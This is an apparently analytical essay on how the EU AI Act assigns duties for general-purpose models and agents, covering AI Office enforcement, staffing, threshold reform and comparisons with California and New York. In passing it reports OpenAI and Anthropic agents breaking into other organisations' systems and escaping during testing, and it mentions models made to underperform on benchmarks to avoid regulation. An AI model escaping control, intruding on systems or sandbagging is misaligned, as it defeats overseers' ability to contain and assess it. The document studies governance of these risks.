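An agent's builder can become the provider of a model it did not train. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a start-up outside the EU, and the start-up sells an agent containing it to customers in Germany. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer is normally the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU, the start-up becomes the provider. If the model poses a systemic risk, the start-up would then have to assess and reduce the model's risks without having seen how it was trained.

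A company also becomes a model's provider if it has another company develop the model on its behalf and places it on the market under its own name. This rule can be hard to apply, as with the custom Gemini model for Siri AI. Apple may be the provider if Google developed the model on Apple's behalf, but Google probably is if it supplied Apple with a version of its own model. The answer depends on details of their agreement that outsiders do not know.

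### The AI Office's wider powers

National authorities generally enforce the rules for AI systems, while the AI Office enforces those for general-purpose models. The original Act made an exception for general-purpose systems whose provider had also developed the model. The 2026 amendments widened the Office's role through a new Article 75a. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Office now enforces the rules for any system developed by the same company as the general-purpose model inside it.

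The Office has gained some of the powers of national market authorities, which can demand documents, inspect premises without notice and reverse-engineer products. It still needs national authorities' help with coercive measures on their territory. Since the high-risk duties do not apply yet, its new role mostly concerns banned practices and transparency.

The AI Office therefore supervises both Claude and Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code. If a start-up builds a coding agent on Claude, the Office supervises Anthropic and a national authority supervises the start-up. Both might have to investigate an incident involving the start-up's agent, though each has direct authority over only one of the companies. Who supervises Siri AI might depend on whether Apple or Google is the provider of its custom Gemini model.

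### What the model's provider must do about other companies' agents

The provider of a systemic-risk model must consider the risks from agents that other companies build with it. The code of practice requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. They must test the model in ways that bring out its abilities in real use, including with tools and agent software.

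Gardhouse and colleagues suggest, for example, that the provider could have an agent handle customers' requests over a long period, change the conditions along the way and watch whether it starts taking unintended actions. The provider must also model how people might misuse the system. When it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and for later improvements in the model's abilities. If the risk is too high, the provider must restrict or delay the model's release, add safeguards and reassess the risk.

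Builders need to know what the provider has learned about the model. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give builders enough documentation for a "good understanding" of the model's abilities and limits. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues think the documentation duty is too vague to help much with agents. A provider could report that its model does well on many tasks and add a few general warnings, and a builder would have few ways to demand more. The builder can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the provider has broken the rules.

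Under the code, providers of systemic-risk models also have to monitor them after release and collect information about incidents and users' experiences. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can see at least some of what agents do with it. If the model is open-weight, the provider depends largely on what other people choose to report. Even a provider that has the records may find it hard to tell whether the model, a tool or a badly chosen permission caused an incident.

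The code has weaker requirements for safeguards designed for agents. It suggests ways to identify agents, rules for how they communicate and tools for monitoring incidents, but lets providers decide which are appropriate. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that it contains little on how to stop an agent in an emergency.

Apart from the duty to inform builders, these obligations apply only if the underlying model is a systemic-risk model. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in designating it as one. This is therefore important for agents built on cheaper models, even if another company's software revealed how capable the model was. The Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary" and has asked for bids from outside experts to help evaluate agents' safety and security.

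### Three criticisms of this division

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that agents fit neither of the Act's main categories. An agent is a complete system, but it may be almost as general as a model. The rules for high-risk systems assume a fairly stable purpose, but an agent may move in and out of high-risk uses from one task to the next. If its builder makes it comply with the strictest rules all the time, those rules will in effect also apply to ordinary tasks such as booking a train ticket.

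They think treating agents more like general-purpose models would not solve the problem. The Act has no equivalent of "systemic risk" to identify the most dangerous agents, and training computation would be a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is. They also expect much of the risk to come from the company that deploys the agent, because it chooses the agent's goals, tools and limits, but the Act puts most of the burden on providers.

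The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, published Meyers and colleagues' paper with support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies sell AI services and could benefit if more responsibility moved to their customers. But Meyers and colleagues also criticise the AI Act for largely overlooking the platforms that distribute models, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, which could help spread warnings about incidents. They also make a more specific complaint that does not depend on who paid for the paper. If an agent that is not high-risk causes a death, and its model is not a systemic risk, the model's provider has no duty under the Act to report the incident or help investigate it. Only the agent's builder might have to report it, under general product rules.

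In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse and colleagues put more weight on what each company can know. A model's provider cannot anticipate every combination of tools, permissions and surroundings, while a builder knows the product but may not understand the model. In their example, Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine as an experiment. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Testing in one office had not shown how the system would handle different customers.

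Gardhouse and colleagues also think the companies that use agents have too few duties. The provider of a high-risk system must design ways for people to oversee it, but in their view the Act does not clearly require the company using the system to adopt them. A company that only makes a tool for agents, such as a connection to a payment service, is neither a model provider nor a system provider, so its duties depend largely on contracts. When several companies' agents deal with each other and something goes wrong, none of the companies may see enough to understand why.

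Nannini and colleagues are more confident that the existing law can work. They advise builders to list everything the agent can do, which data and systems it uses, and whom it affects before working out which laws apply. This is more practical than arguing over whether an agent is more like a system or a model. However, a list made before launch may not cover what the agent does later. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways its provider cannot trace. Their general confidence in the law makes this conclusion more persuasive.

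### The case for keeping the heaviest duties with the model's provider

The main reply to these criticisms is that whoever can test and change the model should bear the duties. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves accept much of this argument. A model's provider decides when to release new abilities, who can use them and which safeguards to train into the model. The provider can also stop the model from revealing sensitive training data more reliably than thousands of builders each adding their own filter. A start-up that rents a closed model cannot retrain it or protect its parameters from theft, so giving the start-up all the systemic-risk duties would achieve little.

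This reply is convincing for dangers that come mainly from the model's abilities, such as help with making weapons, but much less so for dangers that come from the permissions an assistant is given. Anthropic can make Claude less likely to delete emails by mistake, but the assistant's builder decides whether the assistant can delete them and whether it has to ask first. If the assistant is not high-risk, the AI Act does not generally require the builder to test that decision, even if millions of people use the product. Data protection and product liability law may give the builder reasons to be careful, but no AI regulator has to check its work before launch.

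The Commission holds those who make large modifications to a model responsible because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the changes will affect the model's systemic risk. Adding new tools does not count as a modification, but it can have effects that are just as hard to foresee, as when researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. If foreseeability is the right test, responsibility should not depend only on the amount of extra training.

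The reply is hardest to defend for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can test it, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the original provider cannot stop them. A rule that gave duties to everyone who can test and change the model would cover a great many people. The one-third rule avoids this by exempting nearly all of them, including some who make the model more dangerous.

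## Supervising more providers and redrawing the threshold

Because the AI Act exempts nearly everyone who modifies a model or builds an agent, the AI Office can still deal with each systemic-risk provider individually. Doing so takes a lot of staff time and would be hard to sustain if the number of providers grew.

### How the AI Office supervises providers

The duties for providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them for the first year. It read what providers sent and held "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a company discuss how the company assesses and reduces risk. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and expects to continue or intensify them.

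Since 2 August 2026, the Office has had stronger powers to use when talking to a provider is not enough. It can demand information and access to a model for testing, and it can require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine the provider, or make it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

It first used these powers later that month, when it required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission had not sent them to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some for months.

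More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that a Commission spokesman gave the same total for requests about safety, security and training. The two accounts are compatible if most companies received only the general questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions.

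A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the Commission has drafted more detailed procedures for fines and for testing models, including how to choose independent experts. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a recall.

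The first difficult case is that of the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both companies and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Office may therefore have no authority over a dangerous model even when it knows the provider well.

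The Office also has to read reports from outsiders. It has opened separate channels for complaints about AI systems, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels should help it find problems that a provider leaves out of its own reports, but more providers will mean more tips to check.

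### About forty people

The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 of the AI Office's 140 or so staff, as reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The two figures probably describe the same unit at different times. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

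The Office can also call on the scientific panel's 60 independent experts and on the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the summer of 2026 it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, a post for which applications had closed in December 2024. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the post was still vacant and that the safety unit had no head, although it had recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and the British AI Security Institute. At the time, the Office planned to hire 35 more people across all its work by the end of 2025.

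Critics doubt that this is enough. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is about four times as many people as the safety unit has now.

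### What three times as many providers would require

Suppose there are ten systemic-risk providers today and the number rises to 30. The Commission does not publish how long its work takes, so the times in this table are assumptions. A person-week is one person's work for a week, and a full-time employee works 44 weeks a year.

| Task for each provider | Person-weeks a year | 10 providers | 30 providers |
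|---|---|---|---|
| Reading four long reports, at six person-weeks each | 24 | 240 | 720 |
| Testing one model, with five people for eight weeks | 40 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Twelve dialogues, at one person-week each | 12 | 120 | 360 |
| Total | 76 | 760 | 2,280 |
| Full-time staff needed | | 17 | 52 |

With ten providers, these tasks would take less than half of a 40-person unit. With 30, they would take more than the whole unit, leaving nobody to investigate incidents, follow up tips or write guidance. The number of staff needed depends heavily on testing. If the Office tested a third of the models each year instead of all of them, 30 providers would need about 34 staff, but the Office would have to trust providers' own results for the rest.

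Exemptions would reduce the Office's workload mainly after the first year. Suppose all 20 newcomers argue that their models pose no systemic risk, each case takes six person-weeks to read, and the Office tests each model once before deciding. If it exempts 15 of the 20, it still needs about 42 people that year. After that, the 15 would take up little of its time unless something changed.

The workload of outside evaluators would grow similarly. The code of practice normally requires providers to arrange independent tests as well as their own. If each provider releases two models a year and each model needs one set of outside tests for each of the code's four main risks, ten providers would need 80 sets a year and 30 would need 240. If 15 of the 20 newcomers qualified for the code's exemption from outside evaluation, the total for 30 providers would fall to 120.

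Money alone can't quickly increase the number of people who know how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Model developers, evaluation companies and governments all want to hire them. An evaluator whom a developer has paid is also a poor choice to check that developer's model for the AI Office, which further reduces the number of suitable experts.

For a small company, the fixed cost matters most. Brundage thought a company that already took sensible precautions would need at most three extra people, who would cost $450,000 a year at $150,000 each. That is very little for a company with thousands of employees, but it is 6% to 9% of the $5 million to $8 million that a training run at the threshold may cost three years from now. A newcomer without a safety team would have to pay for much more than three extra people.

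A harmonised standard could make compliance easier, because a company that followed it would be legally presumed to meet its duties. The code of practice does not provide this presumption. In October 2026 the European Commission had still not asked Europe's standards bodies to write a standard for general-purpose models.

### The threshold review

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Under Article 51, it must amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or chips have become more efficient. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three. A change would therefore take at least several months.

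Governments have been asking for a revised threshold since before the duties began. In January 2025, France wanted the Commission to update both the threshold and the criteria for designation by August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had chaired one of the code's working groups, also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025.

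The internal list from February 2026 that gave low priority to the designation criteria included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Procedural rules for enforcement came first on it. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. The Commission does not appear to have proposed an update since, and as of early December 2026 the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

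The delay is partly understandable, because the people who want a change don't all want the same one. A higher threshold would satisfy France and Germany but wouldn't capture efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5, which already fall below the present one. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* already said that greater efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine compute thresholds. If the Commission raises the threshold without improving the criteria for designation, the rules will no longer cover too many models, but they will miss more of the models they should cover.

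### Raising the threshold or letting it move

The simplest reform would be to raise the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP. Companies could still calculate in advance whether a model would exceed it. At least 23 of the 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list would fall below the new threshold, so supervisors could concentrate on the newest and largest. Mistral, the only EU developer on that list, would probably benefit.

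But training computation measures danger less well than a higher threshold would imply. A company that found a way to train a frontier-level model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated the model. The new threshold would also become outdated. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $150 million today, but it may cost only $50 million to $80 million in three years. The April 2025 forecast was for about 80 models above that level by the end of 2028.

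A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far, would avoid repeated revisions. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a run of that size costs about $75 million. If a company then trained a model with six times as much compute, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a run of that size would cost about $450 million. Only companies with very large budgets could stay above the threshold.

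A model does not become safer when somebody trains a larger one. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could help a user attack a power grid last year, it still can this year, and more companies can now afford to train one like it. A relative threshold is useful for directing scarce staff to models whose abilities nobody has seen before, but it is much less suitable for deciding when a known danger no longer needs attention. This problem underlies Brundage's question about "systemic-er" risks.

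A threshold tied to the largest training run would also be harder to use. Companies now rarely publish how much computation they use, and those that stay out of the EU don't have to tell the Commission. A provider planning a long training run couldn't be sure where the threshold would be when the run finished, because a competitor's larger run could move it. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a fixed figure once a year, based on the largest run it knew about.

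### Testing what a model can do

The Commission could instead classify models by their test results. CERRE (2025), the think tank that published Meyers and colleagues' paper, criticises the Act's one-dimensional thresholds as a departure from the original plan for a technology-neutral law. A capability test would apply to any model that performed well, however its developer trained it.

A proposal in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* explains how this could work. The Commission would choose several benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, GPQA-Diamond for science, the hardest problems from a maths benchmark called MATH, and HumanEval for short programming tasks. Models that do well on one usually do well on the others. A statistical method called principal components analysis finds the combination of scores that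 captures most of the difference between models, and so gives each benchmark a weight:

capability score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

Here, s is a model's score on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. The Commission would choose a reference model, and any model whose capability score was at least as high as the reference model's would count as having high-impact capabilities.

Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the reference model scores 85, 80, 90 and 95, which gives it a capability score of 86.5. An efficient new model with scores of 84, 82, 92 and 93 gets 86.8 and is above the line, even though it does worse on two of the four tests. An older, larger model with scores of 73, 50, 70 and 88 gets 68.5 and is below it. Using this score would therefore correct both of the compute threshold's main mistakes.

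However, a provider cannot run such a test before the model exists. The Act requires providers to consider risks during development and protect the model from theft, and both must start before training ends. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The strongest models now get nearly full marks on HumanEval, so it can no longer distinguish a frontier model from a merely good one. A developer could also train on the questions to get a high score for its marketing, or make the model underperform to stay below the threshold.

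General scores can also be misleading about particular dangers. Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at one kind of coding but was much weaker at cyberattacks. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) therefore think EU policy should encourage people to develop robust, standardised safety tests, which would help classify models accurately. Some of those tests would be expensive and need the specialists the AI Office already struggles to hire.

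A mixed approach would avoid the worst timing problem. A fairly low compute threshold could identify models early enough for planning, and capability tests could then determine which of them need the full regime. The Commission would still need good tests, but it would not have to run all of them on every general-purpose model.

### Lighter duties for less dangerous models

In 2024 the code's drafters mentioned tiers as a way to cope with more providers. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues recommend a similar approach to testing, with the most rigorous and expensive safety evaluations required only for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields.

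For example, the first tier could begin at 10^24 FLOP. A provider in this tier would notify the AI Office, share the model's results on a few standard tests, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A provider whose model reached the reference capability score would also have to commission outside evaluations and assess all the main risks in detail. The Office would learn from the first tier which companies were approaching the frontier, and complying with that tier would cost each company a modest amount.

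It would also put many more companies on the Office's list. Fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote in 2025, and there are probably more now. If the Office spent two person-weeks a year on each of 60 companies in the lower tier, it would need about three full-time employees. That is manageable only if the Office rarely has to check whether a company belongs in the upper tier. The models that most need this check are those with an unexpected dangerous ability, which a few standard tests could easily miss.

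Tiers would therefore save money mainly by accepting a higher chance of mistakes in the lower tier. This may be sensible if the alternative is 30 long reports that nobody has time to read. The Commission could introduce some of the tiering through the code of practice. But Article 55 gives every systemic-risk provider the same four duties, so formally setting different duties for each tier would require changing the law.

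### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a larger change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that the law should identify the large companies that develop frontier AI, for instance by their annual spending on AI research and development, and regulate how those companies manage risk. The law would not cover a small company, even if it trained a model above a compute threshold.

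Applying the law to the company suits dangers that are not tied to any one released model. A company may use a powerful model internally for months, give too many employees access to its parameters, or ignore warnings from its own safety staff. It may also improve a model mainly through methods that a compute threshold measures poorly. A supervisor can then examine all of this without first deciding whether two versions are legally the same model. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents are good examples, because the AI Office already knew the companies well but the status of the escaped models was unclear.

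It would also make the number of regulated companies more predictable. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, ten small companies could each do a cheap training run without any of them becoming regulated. A company would usually take several years to reach the threshold, which would give it time to hire safety staff.

Spending measures a company's size, though, and a small company can have a dangerous model. Chinese developers have stayed a few months behind the frontier with much smaller computing budgets, and better algorithms may make this easier. A developer could also move spending to a partner or a separate company, so the law would need rules for adding up the budgets of related firms. Company-based regulation is therefore most convincing if the greatest risks come from the few richest laboratories. If capability spreads quickly, it would miss many of the developers with dangerous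 models.

The Commission could not introduce it by delegated act, because Article 51 classifies models. A model-based test could remain as a fallback to cover efficient newcomers, but it would need better criteria for designation.

### Duties for widely used agents

None of these changes would cover a company that builds a popular assistant on someone else's model. The EU could give such companies separate duties. They might have to test what happens when a million copies of the assistant receive the same malicious message, require users' approval before large payments, keep records of serious mistakes, and be able to switch off one dangerous function without disabling the whole assistant.

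The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, already sets extra duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had well over this number, and the Commission has since designated it as a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, considers the Digital Services Act the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use. She thinks the AI Act is still necessary because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how developers build and train models.

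An assistant that only sorts mail and pays bills may be neither a platform nor a search engine, however popular it is. New duties under the AI Act could fill this gap. But they could also repeat requirements in data protection, consumer and product liability law, and the assistant's makers would have to answer to several regulators about the same incident. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes that regulating by reach could require regulators to develop new expertise in social harms such as bias and misinformation.

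The number of users is also a crude test, because it ignores what an assistant can do in their accounts. A better rule would also consider permissions. It could, for example, cover assistants that can spend money, send messages or change files for more than a certain number of people. Even then, a hundred small assistants that shared a faulty model or add-on could together cause as much harm as one large assistant without any reaching the threshold.

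### California and New York

Two American states have already combined a model test with a company test. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue the previous year. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

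Under SB 53, smaller developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information when they release a model, report critical safety incidents and comply with its whistleblower protections. The law therefore has two tiers, both starting at the same amount of computation.

New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and had no revenue test. It also counted models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

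| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to apply | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training computation | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

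California's revenue test protects start-ups, but it also lets a developer with billions of dollars from investors and few customers avoid the main duties. The EU has no such exception, although its code allows small companies to report in less detail. But California's rules on internal use cover a danger that the EU's model rules handle badly. SB 53 also requires a state department to advise the legislature each year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. The EU can change its threshold faster but has no yearly deadline for considering a change.

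The federal government has challenged separate state rules but has not set a different threshold. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to propose a national law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so both states' thresholds stand unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

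### Five companies under each rule

Five invented companies, all active in the EU, California and New York, show how much the choice of rule matters:

- A frontier laboratory has just completed the largest training run so far, at 10^27 FLOP. It earns $20 billion a year, spends $10 billion on AI research and has 60 million EU users for its own assistant.
- An older developer sells one model, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and now far behind the frontier. It earns $300 million and spends $150 million on research.
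- An efficient developer has trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as the reference model. It earns $100 million and spends $200 million on research.
- A fine-tuner downloads another company's open-weight model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and adds 10^23. The extra training makes the model much better at cyberattacks and removes its safeguards. The company earns $20 million.
- An assistant maker has 50 million EU users and trains nothing. It rents its model from the frontier laboratory, earns $2 billion and spends $200 million on AI research.

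The table shows which companies each rule would cover. "Tiers" means light duties for models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP and full duties for models that pass the capability test. The rule for agents covers assistants that can act for at least 45 million EU users.

| Rule | Frontier laboratory | Older developer | Efficient developer | Fine-tuner | Assistant maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU today, 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes, unless exempted | Only if designated | No | No |
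| Fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | Only if designated | No | No |
| A tenth of the largest run | Yes | No | Only if designated | No | No |
| Capability test | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tiers | Full duties | Light duties | Full duties | No | No |
| $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Duties for widely used agents | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, all duties | No | No | No | No |
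| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Every rule covers the frontier laboratory, so the rules differ mainly in how they treat other developers. The present EU threshold covers the older developer, whose model adds little danger, and leaves out the efficient one unless the Commission acts. The higher and relative thresholds exclude the older developer but still miss the efficient one. Only the capability test and the tiers treat both developers correctly, but they also depend most on good tests and experienced staff.

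The assistant maker's $2 billion in revenue makes no difference in California or New York, because it has not trained a frontier model. It comes under supervision only if the law regulates agents directly. A rule for agents would work well alongside a capability test, since the two address different dangers. Together they would cover the frontier laboratory, the efficient developer and the assistant maker, without adding the older developer.

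No rule in the table covers the fine-tuner, although its model may be the most dangerous for some purposes. Its extra training is only 0.3% of the original amount, far below the EU's one-third mark. If the Commission could find the company, it could still try to treat the company as a provider because it removed the safeguards.

The original developer is better placed to test for this danger before it releases the parameters. It must do so today because its model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. With a fixed threshold of 10^26, or a relative one based on the laboratory's largest training run, it would have to do so only if the Commission designated its model. Raising the threshold could therefore leave nobody responsible for checking what the fine-tuner might turn the model into.
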